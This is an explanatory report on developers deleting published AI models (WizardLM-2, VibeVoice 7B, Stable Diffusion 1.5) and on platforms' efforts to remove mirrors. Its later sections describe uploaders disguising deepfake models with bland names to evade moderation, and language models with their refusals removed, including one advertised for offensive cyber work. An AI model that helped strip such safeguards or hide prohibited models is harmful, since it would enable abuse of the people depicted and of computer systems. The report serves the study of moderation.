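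The plain average also has a weakness, since it gives the 50 adversarial attacks as much weight as the 2,850 continuation prompts. If every prompt counts equally, WizardLM-2 does slightly better than Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, with about 112 failures against 136, and the base model has 949. WizardLM-2 falls behind Mixtral 8x7B Instruct in the plain average because it failed two adversarial prompts and the other models failed none, but two failures are far too few to show that it was easier to attack.

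WizardLM-2's large lead over its base model is less impressive than it looks. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so it will often finish an insult if given the start of one. Training a model to answer helpfully removes much of this behavior, even when politeness isn't a goal. Mistral's own instruct version of Mixtral 8x22B would have been a better comparison, but Mistral released it only on the day OctoAI published the results.

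Still, the base model, which Mistral had put online the week before, failed more than eight times as many prompts as WizardLM-2. Anyone who wanted a large model to write abuse already had a better one. Microsoft had similarly argued in its March letter that wide distribution may make little difference if a model poses no greater risk than what is already available. By that reasoning, WizardLM-2 probably led to very little additional toxic text.

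This test provides limited evidence. OctoAI was offering access to WizardLM-2 when it published the results, so it gained if the model looked safe, and Vijil gained if readers thought such tests were worth buying. OctoAI published pass rates without the prompts or answers, so outsiders cannot check the grading. Since the weights were available, a second laboratory could have repeated the test with its own prompts, which would have been more convincing.

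The test also covered only toxicity, so, as with Galactica, a polite answer could pass even if it was dangerous or false. The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to look for harmful tasks more generally, and Vijil's scores don't show whether WizardLM-2 would have satisfied it. The scores do suggest that the model would have passed the one test the team admitted missing, and that the test would have delayed the release by a few days at most.

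### Microsoft's silence

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the result of its toxicity test or released WizardLM-2 again. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* expected the model to return but couldn't give a date. In June 2026, the developers' Hugging Face account, *WizardLM*, had no public models.

The team's older models had also disappeared. On 26 April 2024, ten days after the apology, ethanc8 (2024) noted in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* that the team seemed to have deleted everything, and began collecting links to copies. Some of the older models were available again by around the end of 2024, when Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* listing included ten of them, for chat, programming and mathematics, but not WizardLM-2.

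This is hard to explain if the only obstacle was one quick test. Vijil tested three models in less than a week, and its results suggest that WizardLM-2 would have done well. Microsoft may have found something else in a fuller review, or it may have lost interest as newer models came out. Some Slashdot readers joked that the model had given answers the Chinese government wouldn't like, but no evidence supports that. The team's own explanation is still the best available for the initial removal, but it doesn't explain why the model never came back.

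### The copies in 2026

Alpindale's mirror had 9,808 downloads in July 2026, more than two years after the deletion. That is about 14 times the figure for the largest Galactica model, which Meta never removed. Downloads are not a count of people, but the mirror had clearly become the standard version of the model. Its page also lists scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

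Other people use the model through companies that run it for them. LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* listed four providers in May 2026. According to ModelsLab's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2026), ModelsLab added the model to its catalog on 20 February that year, 22 months after Microsoft's apology. In October, OpenRouter's marketplace page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* still offered access for $0.62 per million tokens.

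Some of these services may be passing requests to the same supplier, since ModelsLab, OpenRouter and WaveSpeed, in *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*, all charge $0.62 and open with the same description. If that supplier dropped the model, several sellers could lose it at once. But any of them could offer it again by downloading the mirror and renting suitable hardware.

All three sellers list the model under Microsoft's name and call it "Microsoft AI's most advanced Wizard model". OpenRouter's description doesn't mention that Microsoft withdrew the model, and neither does the card on alpindale's mirror, which is mostly a copy of the original from 15 April 2024. New users could easily suppose that Microsoft still endorses the model, and Microsoft deleted the one page where it could have told them otherwise.

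### What the deletion changed

The deletion probably made the model better known. OctoAI described a surge of interest, with Reddit users clamoring for a model that they presumed was toxic. Windows Report corrected a rumor that the released version was entirely "uncensored". On Slashdot, several commenters treated "safety testing" as a polite term for censorship, and a model that skipped it sounds attractive to people who think that way. Reddit users were still comparing WizardLM-2 with other models after the deletion. Smol AI's *wizardlm-2-8x22b* lists a newsletter issue that covered both those comparisons and Meta's Llama 3, which came out after the deletion.

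Nobody measured how much of this interest the deletion caused. A free model with results close to GPT-4's would have been popular anyway, and OctoAI was hosting it before the news broke. The deletion's clearest effect was on timing, since it gave anyone with the files a reason to share them. While Microsoft's page was still up, there was no hurry to download 282 GB and little reason to publish a second copy.

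Microsoft also gave up its remaining influence over the model's users. If it had kept the page and removed only the files, it could have posted a warning, its test results and advice on filtering the output. A company that had built WizardLM-2 into a customer service tool would have wanted to know about any kinds of prompt on which the model failed. Microsoft could have published findings useful to everyone with a copy at any time after April 2024.

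Users also lost an easy way to check that their copy was genuine. On 26 April, ethanc8 warned that the mirrors on the list might not be identical to the originals. Users would normally check this by comparing file hashes, which Hugging Face displays on a model's page, but the official hashes disappeared when Microsoft deleted the repository. Two people who had downloaded the original separately could still compare their hashes, and a match would be good evidence that neither had altered the file, but most later users would have had to trust a stranger's upload.

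There were still reasons to delete the model. When Microsoft's researchers took the files down, they didn't know how it would score, and leaving it on the official page would have led to more downloads. Leaving a model up after discovering a missed check would also signal to a company's other teams that the check was optional. Some people who clicked on a dead link must have given up and used another model. These would be sensible reasons to delete a more dangerous model immediately, although the people most determined to misuse it would be the most likely to look for a mirror.

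The deletion was probably most effective for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team had announced it but apparently not yet uploaded it, so Microsoft could withhold it by not publishing it. Two years later, no downloadable copy was known, though the largest model's card on alpindale's mirror still listed the 70B as "the first choice in the same size".

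## Deleting published weights after misuse: VibeVoice and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because its researchers had skipped a test, but it deleted the larger version of its speech generator VibeVoice in September 2025 because people were misusing it. A year earlier, Runway, an AI company in New York, had removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face after researchers connected it with child sexual abuse imagery, though Runway gave a different reason.

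Misuse is a better reason to delete a model than a missed test, but deletion is less effective against it because the people misusing the model already have the files. The developer also can't fix misuse by testing the same weights and republishing them, as the WizardLM team had promised to do after missing a test.

### A model that imitates voices

VibeVoice reads a script aloud as a conversation. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025, according to the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025). It can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers, and Microsoft suggested using it for podcasts.

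Long recordings are difficult for a language model because sound contains so much data. VibeVoice compresses audio by a factor of 3,200, from 24,000 samples a second to 7.5 steps a second. Ninety minutes of speech therefore takes 40,500 steps, which fits within the limit of about 64,000 that the smaller version can handle at once. A language model from Alibaba's Qwen family processes the script and tracks which speaker is talking. A much smaller network then generates the sound by starting with random noise and gradually refining it.

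Microsoft published two sizes, VibeVoice-1.5B and a larger one that it called both VibeVoice-Large and VibeVoice-7B. The numbers in the names refer only to the language model inside each one, and Hugging Face lists the complete models at 3 billion and 9 billion parameters. The larger version can generate only about 45 minutes of speech but sounds slightly more natural.

Both versions can clone a voice from a recording and read a script in that voice. LeeAeron's *VibeVoice* reproduces Microsoft's card for the larger model, which ruled out live deepfakes on phone or video calls and imitating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent".

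The card also says that Microsoft had added a spoken notice that the recording is AI-generated, an inaudible watermark, and a log of users' requests for detecting abuse. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page for a mirror of the whole model family, describes these safeguards as "baked into the released weights". That can't be true of the log, because a copy running on somebody's own computer sends Microsoft nothing to record.

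### Nine days online

Microsoft published the larger model's weights on 26 August, a day after the first release. On 4 September it deleted them from Hugging Face and removed the project's code from GitHub.

The clearest record of that day comes from a volunteer who was backing up the project and left notes on PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a page in the main public index of Python software. The volunteer wrote that Microsoft had deleted the 7B model and the GitHub repository "earlier today", and that the backup contained the code from about two days before. On 5 September the volunteer added that the repository was public again, with a statement from Microsoft but without its code.

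AEmotion Studio dates the deletion to 5 September instead. The volunteer's date is more likely to be right, because the volunteer's notes were written at the time and the later date may come from Microsoft's statement. The first mirror went up on 4 September, when an account called aoi-ot uploaded the larger model's weights to Hugging Face. That was a day before the deletion by AEmotion Studio's date, but the same day by the volunteer's.

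Microsoft said it had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't say what people had done, how many had done it or whether anyone was harmed. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the project's documentation, uses stronger language, with only the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" under installation and usage. The misuse was probably voice cloning, since the card's first prohibition was about impersonation, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

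The decision is hard to judge because the statement gives so little detail. It could refer to a handful of joke recordings of celebrities or to a wave of fraudulent phone calls, and a bank that verifies customers by voice would have wanted to know which.

### The copies and the volunteer fork

The larger model's files total 17.6 GB and take under two and a half minutes to download over a gigabit connection. The packaged code on PyPI is about 80 kilobytes. Nine days was far more time than anyone needed to copy both.

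Other people then copied aoi-ot's upload. One Hugging Face user duplicated it and thanked aoi-ot at the top of the new page, titled *VibeVoice*. AEmotion Studio also used aoi-ot's files, so that its software, MAESTRO, could fetch every version of VibeVoice from one place instead of several Microsoft repositories. LeeAeron took the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese platform where Microsoft had also published them, so deleting the Hugging Face repository alone could not remove every official source.

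Many of these mirrors get few downloads. LeeAeron's page showed 64 in a month, and the duplicate of aoi-ot's upload showed 3. But anyone can still copy a rarely downloaded mirror if a more popular one disappears.

The code mattered as much as the weights, because standard software couldn't load VibeVoice's unusual design and somebody with only the weights would have had no easy way to run the model. The smaller model's discussion pages on Hugging Face list a thread titled "The github repo is deleted" with 30 comments, and another with 12 comments about the Transformers library failing to recognize the model. Transformers is Hugging Face's free software for loading and running models, and many other programs depend on it.

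Volunteers almost immediately restored what Microsoft had removed. vibevoice-community (2025) began as a backup on the day of the deletion and became a fork, a separate version of the code that other people maintain. On 6 September, two days after the deletion, the volunteers announced in the notes on PyPI that unofficial training code was coming soon. Microsoft had put training code on its to-do list but hadn't released any.

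The fork now includes that code, and its page invites people to adapt VibeVoice to "a new language or a new voice". Training on many recordings of one person could presumably produce a closer imitation than a single sample does. Training also has harmless uses, such as teaching the model Hungarian. The volunteers provide a setting that turns voice cloning off, but users can choose to leave cloning on.

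Other projects have since built on the fork and the mirrors. brenth82's *VibeVoice* is a fork of the fork. Hugging Face's *datavibe*, a guide to training the model, uses aoi-ot's upload as its starting point in place of the missing original. If Hugging Face removed that repository, people following the guide would get an error until somebody changed the address.

### What Microsoft kept online

Microsoft deleted the larger model but left VibeVoice-1.5B available. On 11 September 2025, a week after the deletion, Hugging Face still listed the smaller model under Microsoft's account, with 255,000 downloads. In August 2026, the file list on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page showed that the weights had not changed since the company first uploaded them.

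Microsoft went on distributing the smaller model, which is odd if cloning was the problem. AEmotion Studio notes that it clones voices in exactly the same way as the larger model, and describes the larger one's advantage in speech rhythm and consistency as marginal. Microsoft hasn't explained its decision. It may have thought that the larger model's extra quality made the difference between a convincing fake and an obvious one, or that removing the code would stop casual users of the smaller one.

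Microsoft has also changed its account of what it did. In its 5 September statement, which the volunteer copied, the company said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not have met that condition, because other people already had the weights and the code.

ivanrdg's (2025) copy of the project's page, *VibeVoice*, still had the original wording that December. Microsoft later replaced that wording. The current notice keeps the date of 5 September 2025 but says only that "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". This is more accurate, since it describes something Microsoft did, and it no longer suggests that the code will return once the model is safe. But it doesn't mention the 7B weights, so a reader who starts there would not learn that Microsoft also deleted a model.

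On 3 December 2025, Microsoft released the next model in the family, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, with tighter limits on voice cloning. Users of this small model, which starts speaking within about a third of a second, can't give it a recording to imitate. They choose from a set of ready-made voices, a restriction Microsoft says is partly meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes. AEmotion Studio counts 25 of these voices and explains that Microsoft withheld the component needed to make new ones. Copies of the published files therefore don't include that component.

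The restriction doesn't seem to have deterred many people. In July 2026, Microsoft's list of the family's models, *VibeVoice*, showed 649,000 monthly downloads for the realtime model and 35,000 for VibeVoice-1.5B. Speed and size probably explain much of the difference. The list also included a speech recognition model from January 2026, but not the larger speech generator.

Meanwhile, the deleted model was becoming easier to use. An account called vibevoice published a version of the 7B weights converted for Transformers, with short examples of how to clone a voice from a recording and train the model further. Transformers added official support for VibeVoice in version 5.17.0, on 10 September 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The standard library could now load the model, so users no longer needed the volunteers' fork.

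The account that contributed that change is named pengzhiliang, and Microsoft's VibeVoice paper lists Zhiliang Peng as first author. The original project had planned to join Transformers, so it looks like one of its own researchers completed the integration a year late. It isn't clear whether Microsoft approved the change. If it did, the company removed the code from its own page because of misuse and then helped add equivalent code to a far more widely used library.

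### Abuse images in an image generator's training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was public for much longer than VibeVoice before its developer removed it. Runway created the model in 2022, and another company, Stability AI, paid for the computing power. The model makes pictures from written descriptions by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, guided by the text.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed version of the picture. Its width and height shrink by a factor of eight, according to the developers' description reproduced in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 786,432 numbers, while the compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This reduction helped people run the model on home computers, where nobody else sees what they ask for.

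The developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on parts of LAION-5B, an index of web images and their captions. LAION, the nonprofit that made it, published links instead of the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it had to download the images first. The model card warned that LAION-5B contained "adult material" and was not fit for use in products without further safety measures.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the index also contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION took the whole index offline immediately. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION then worked for eight months with Stanford and with child protection groups in Canada and Britain. It deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images and released a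 cleaned version at the end of August 2024.

Correcting LAION's index did not change the models already trained on the old version. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the cleanup and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. His group had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit pictures.

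IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) asserts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on abuse material, like every other model that used LAION-5B. This is probably true, but the evidence is indirect, because Stanford found links to the material in the dataset's index and the model's developers used only parts of that index. The first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps. At the model card's figure of 2,048 images per step, it could have covered at most 485 million of the roughly two billion images with English captions. Later stages used smaller selections. Some of the abusive images may well have been among the images used, but a link in the index doesn't prove that the model was trained on the image.

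A generator trained without any of those pictures could still be used to make abuse images, although it might take more work. A model that has learned about children and about adult pornography separately may be able to combine them. Some offenders also trained open models further on real abuse images to make new pictures of particular victims, as Stanford and the child safety organization Thorn had reported in June 2023. That October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

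IEEE Spectrum also argues that using such a model harms the children in the training images again, even if the user only wants a landscape. People will disagree about how far this applies to a few thousand links in an index of billions. If the argument is right, a company has reason to stop distributing the model even when copies remain everywhere else.

### Runway's planned deprecation

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August 2024. On Friday, as ABC News reported, the company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. Deprecation means phasing out old software, usually in favor of something newer.

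The explanation is partly plausible. The model was two years old, and Stability AI had released later versions trained on filtered data. A company might not want to be responsible for a model that none of its staff maintain.

But people were still using Stable Diffusion 1.5 heavily. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that it had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month, the most of any image generator on the site. Many of those were probably automatic requests by other programs. Even so, a company retiring a model this popular could have left the files up with a notice and given users time to switch to another model.

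The timing suggests that Runway may also have been responding to outside pressure. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had contacted the company to ask why the model was still available. IEEE Spectrum wrote that Runway was "seemingly" responding to such questions. French authorities had charged the chief executive of Telegram that Wednesday, in a case partly about abuse images on the messaging app, and Harris thought this would make technology founders worry about their own liability. Hugging Face told the magazine that it had not removed the model itself and referred it to Runway, which didn't reply.

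The questions probably at least hurried the removal along, though Runway may have planned it months before and the timing may have been a coincidence. The company never publicly linked its decision to the Stanford finding, and the public record contains no admission that anyone had misused the model.

### Identical files and broken addresses

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after its removal from Hugging Face because Civitai was already hosting it, along with hundreds of derivatives, and kept them up. A Civitai spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the company didn't know what data Runway had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

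Mirrors also appeared on Hugging Face. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172 keeps an archive copy and points to another from an account called Comfy-Org. The main file in Comfy-Org's copy has the same hash as Runway's original, so a user who downloads it gets exactly the model Runway removed. Comfy-Org also offers a compressed version that makes much the same images but has a different hash, so a search for the original's hash would miss it.

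The deletion did disrupt software that downloaded the model from Runway's address. Programs often contain a short name such as "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" and use it to download the files the first time they run. Machines that had already stored the files kept working, but new installations got an error.

Nothing in the error showed what had happened. aki0327, in *\[License Agreement Error\] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, describes trying to get the model for Automatic1111, a popular program for making images at home. The user wanted to use DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject. Since the page wouldn't load, aki0327 assumed the problem was with accepting the license and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended a mirror with the same content.

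This user fixed the problem by replacing one address with another. That was inconvenient for an honest hobbyist and would have been no harder for an offender. The maintainers of a large product might have had to find the old address in dozens of places, including code written by people who had left.

Professional developers have had similar trouble with other models. The maintainers of Transformers switched off tests for Moshiko, a speech model, because its weights had disappeared, according to Releasebot's notes for October 2026.

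### The two deletions compared

Runway left its model up for far longer than Microsoft, but people could still get both models after the deletion.

| | VibeVoice 7B | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time online before deletion** | 9 days, from 26 August to 4 September 2025 | More than a year and a half, from 2022 to 29 August 2024 |
| **Reason the developer gave** | People had used it outside its stated purpose | Planned deprecation of research models and code |
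| **What the developer deleted** | The 7B weights on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub, but not the 1.5B weights | The model's repository on Hugging Face |
| **First mirror** | The day of the deletion at the latest | Civitai had a copy before the deletion |
| **Availability in 2026** | Several mirrors of the 7B weights, with support in Transformers from September | Several mirrors, including a file identical to the original |

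Microsoft deleted VibeVoice quickly, by most standards, after noticing the misuse. Acting sooner might have reduced the number of people with copies, but one person with a copy was enough to start the mirrors. Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 had so many users by 2024 that deleting it a week earlier would have made little difference.

When Microsoft deleted the VibeVoice code, the model was new and hardly any software could run it, so the deletion created a real obstacle for people who had only the weights. That obstacle might have lasted longer if the code had not already been public for ten days. By the time Runway acted, many programs could run Stable Diffusion, so taking down the company's own code would have stopped very few people.

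The stated reasons also affected what later users learned. The volunteers who kept VibeVoice available repeated Microsoft's statement about misuse in their own notes, so people who found the model there had some warning. Runway's explanation contained nothing that a platform like Civitai, which was asking for evidence of misuse, could act on. flishh's mirror uses Runway's term and describes the original as "now deprecated". Its visitors learn that the training data included adult material, but nothing about the abuse images or Thiel's call to withdraw such models.

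## Removing copies from hosting platforms

Somebody has to find each mirror of a withdrawn model, such as WizardLM-2, VibeVoice or Stable Diffusion 1.5, and persuade the platform hosting it to take it down. Platforms can remove a file within days when a report identifies it and it plainly breaks their rules. They have done much worse with large numbers of disguised copies, and with models that their rules don't clearly cover.

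### From a report to a removal

On Hugging Face, anyone can report a repository through the site or by email, and staff then judge it against the company's content policy. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside record of the rules, explains that the company can remove content or suspend accounts and uploaders can complain about a decision. ConductAtlas also describes a separate copyright process, in which Hugging Face may disable a model after a formal notice and the uploader can contest this with a counter-notice. Whether a developer has grounds to send a notice depends on the license and the law.

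A hosting platform can remove a model quickly after a precise report. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious model files, describes a model on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell, code that gives an attacker control of the computer that runs it. The researchers reported the model, and Hugging Face removed it within two days. This was an easy case because the file attacked the people who downloaded it and had no legitimate use.

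Hugging Face has not always treated similar models alike. In 2023 it removed several models that imitated China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder objected to one as impersonation without consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, models that did essentially the same thing with President Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

### Finding the copies

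Comparing file hashes is the most exact way to find copies. Civitai identifies each model on its site by a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and two different files will practically never share one by accident. A platform could keep a list of the hashes of files it has removed, check every new upload against it, and block exact copies without human review.

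Searching for copies by file hash finds only exact duplicates, because changing a single byte gives a file a completely different hash. Compressed and retrained copies therefore don't match the original. Editing the descriptive text stored inside the file also prevents a match, though the model behaves exactly as before.

Adapters cause a further problem because they are small enough to upload easily by the thousand. An adapter is a file that changes what a larger model produces, for example by teaching an image generator one person's face. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the larger model's table of weights, *W*, stays fixed. The adapter contains two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and the software runs the model with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold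 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many.

A user can also save *W* + *BA* as a new complete model. The adapter then no longer exists as a separate file, so a search for its hash finds nothing. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of image models advertised for uses that major platforms prohibit or restrict, found 63 whose developers reported merging adapters this way.

Hugging Face could probably catch lightly edited copies by comparing the hashes it already keeps for the chunks of each file. Editing the description in a file would change only one or two chunks, but retraining or compressing the model would change nearly all of them. Methods that compare weights, like the one in *Spanner*, can link a retrained model to its parent. They would also link harmless derivatives to that parent, so someone would still have to decide which models to remove.

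Searching by name is simpler, and it can find altered copies that hashes miss, provided the uploader has labeled them honestly. Wang and colleagues relied on this in their survey. They took 99 keywords from platforms' own rules, entered them into the search engines of eight platforms, and used a language model to sort the results. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 models, about three quarters of them for sexual or nude images. (The total is broad, since it includes material that is legal in many countries and allowed on some of the platforms.)

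Wang and colleagues found only 621 of those models through Hugging Face's keyword search. They also surveyed an archive site that lists models from many platforms and links to stored copies. It listed 2,099 models with files on Hugging Face, over three times as many as the search had found. The files were in 942 repositories, of which 62% had no description and another 18% had an empty one, so the search engine had very little text to match.

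Wang and colleagues describe four developers who made copies of their models easier to trace by putting 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the descriptions of 12 models. Anyone who copies the description along with the model also copies the phrases, which the developer can search for. On a platform with strict political moderation, the phrases may also cause the copy to be removed automatically. This works only against careless copying, since deleting the phrases takes a few seconds.

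Platforms could instead test what a model does. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested popular image-editing models on Hugging Face by giving them a picture and asking for a topless version. Seven of the top nine produced one. In August 2026 the group said it had built a prototype to run such tests automatically on apps hosted by the platform. Renaming an app or altering its files would not defeat this kind of test. Stored adapters would be harder to test, because the platform would have to pair each one with a suitable larger model, generate pictures and judge them.

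### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The best evidence on large-scale removal comes from Civitai, which in May 2025 banned all models designed to imitate real people.

Civitai had previously allowed these models while prohibiting pornographic images of the people they depicted. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) pointed out that the site nevertheless made it easy to combine a model of a celebrity with a pornographic one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models with a "Celebrity" label, which had almost 15 million downloads in total, and found that one user had uploaded 975.

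Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of 231,252 Civitai models as of 19 January 2025. Civitai had marked 33,804 of the adapters, about 15%, as depicting a "person of interest". The researchers used three language models to identify these people from file names and tags, and kept an answer only if at least two of the three agreed on the name and country. They identified 8,243 individuals, including actors, adult performers and athletes.

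Civitai moved toward the ban in stages, under pressure from payment processors. In April it stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Wang and colleagues date the new policy to 23 April. Of the models in their survey that the archive site added that month, 79% came from Civitai on 24 April. The timing suggests that people were saving models before Civitai banned most of them.

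The full ban followed in May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited the payment processors and new legislation. Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before deleting the models. Users had already begun organizing on Discord to save copies, and the delay gave them time to finish.

Members of the group downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, sometimes with a program that transferred them in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People could look up a model on a separate archive site by its original name, Civitai address or SHA-256 hash. Each model's page on the archive showed sample images and linked to one or more copies on Hugging Face.

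404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* explains how a reporter traced the copies that July. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a spreadsheet with the name, former address and hash of each model Civitai had deleted, at least 50,000 in total. The reporter entered these details into the archive site and followed its links to Hugging Face, which was hosting more than 5,000 of the deleted models.

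That is roughly a tenth of the list, but the other nine tenths had not necessarily disappeared. The reporter could find only the copies that the archive had indexed, and the archive's volunteers were still adding more. The method also missed copies on other platforms, in private repositories and on people's own computers. It could not have found a model merged into a larger one unless someone had recorded the connection. Five thousand is therefore a minimum for one platform about two months after the ban.

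The number of deletions is less certain than the number of copies. Wagner and Cetinic's January data contained about 16,000 fewer real-person models than the list of deletions. New uploads could explain some of the difference, but Civitai had taken more than two years to accumulate the first 34,000. The list may also have included models that Civitai had never marked as depicting real people, or counted versions of the same model separately.

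### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. Its policy prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly prohibit models that imitate real people. 404 Media found that the vast majority of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities, and Civitai had deleted them because people were using such models for pornography. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire.

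More than a week later the models were still up, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. It found some models whose file names openly described pornographic images of named women, and at least one for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face's policy clearly prohibited these models. A spokesperson replied that the company was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it.

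Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses. By 24 July the company had removed only some of the models, and it had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Transformer soon found many more models in the same accounts.

Hugging Face probably could have found most of the 5,000 itself. The archive indexed copies by their original hashes, which suggests that the uploaders had changed the names but not the files. With Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet, the company could have compared 50,000 hashes with those of its stored files, so the misleading names wouldn't have mattered. But it would first have had to decide that the models broke its rules, and there is no sign that it did so for the whole group.

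The archive was still working in 2026. Wang and colleagues traced its Hugging Face links to 3,820 files from 424 accounts. About a third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Two of them contained the same 9,982 files, judging by the file names, and the survey had identified 365 of these as models for prohibited or restricted uses. To remove those models, Hugging Face would have to pick out the 365 files or delete all 9,982, and it would have to do this in both repositories because each probably holds copies of the same models.

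*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the website 4chan where people exchange fake sexual images of real women and men. The researchers collected links to 1,451 sexually explicit models in early 2026, and nearly all the links led to a single archive. The original platform had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but the board's users could still download them. The sample included only working links, so it left out any model that had vanished completely and can't show what share of deleted models survive.

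Hugging Face also came under political pressure. On 30 July, two days after the AI Forensics report, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which a lawmaker cited "apparent serious flaws" in the company's moderation. The lawmaker asked what review Hugging Face carried out before an image-editing app became public.

### Models with their refusals removed

The celebrity models were hard to find because uploaders had disguised them. Language models with their refusals removed are usually easy to find because their makers advertise them with words like "abliterated" and "uncensored". The difficulty with these models is deciding which ones break the rules.

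*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the platform had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or write malicious code. A model that answers every question could help with all of these, but its maker may have designed it for something else, such as fiction or legitimate security testing. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

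In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". The model was a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. On 11 November, its creator was still offering another version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed on the platform, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's derivative, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also remained, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed the first model but not the other two.

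The company may have acted on a report about the first model and received none about the rest. It may also have treated the name as proof of what the model was for. A rule based on names would be easy to apply, but an uploader could comply just by choosing a blander one. If the creator's two GLM-5.3 versions had similar abilities, the takedown removed the more explicit name but did little to limit access to those abilities.

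### The odds of removing every copy

Even a very effective removal effort is unlikely to eliminate a model that many people have copied. If there are *n* public copies and platforms remove each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that they remove all of them is *p*ⁿ.

| Public copies | Chance that all disappear if *p* = 0.95 | Chance that all disappear if *p* = 0.99 | Average number left if *p* = 0.95 |
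|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 5 |

If platforms have a 95% chance of removing each copy, they have slightly less than an even chance of removing all of them when there are 14. To have a 95% chance of removing all of 100 copies, they would need about a 99.95% chance of removing each one.

Removals aren't really independent, which can make the odds better or worse. If all 100 copies are identical and on the same platform, one decision and a hash search could remove them all, so the chance of success could be close to 95% rather than 0.6%. But if just one copy is on a site that ignores complaints, the chance is close to zero however well the other sites respond. Wang and colleagues found that the archive site in their survey published neither a content policy nor a takedown procedure.

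Private copies make complete removal even less likely. If three people have private copies in addition to 20 public ones, and each has an even chance of deleting theirs, the probability that every copy disappears falls from 36% to about 4.5%. The celebrity models in *Deepfakes on Demand* had been downloaded around 440 times each on average. If 440 people each had a 99% chance of deleting their copy, the chance that none would survive is about 1.2%. One person can download a model more than once, and the most popular models must have raised the average. But however many private copies there are, platforms can't delete them.

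### The value of partial removal

A platform can reduce misuse without removing every copy, because some people will give up if a model becomes harder to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made this argument to Stokel-Walker about models whose refusals had been removed. Woodward said determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making models without safeguards available to everyone. 404 Media similarly expected Civitai's ban to hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography "at least temporarily".

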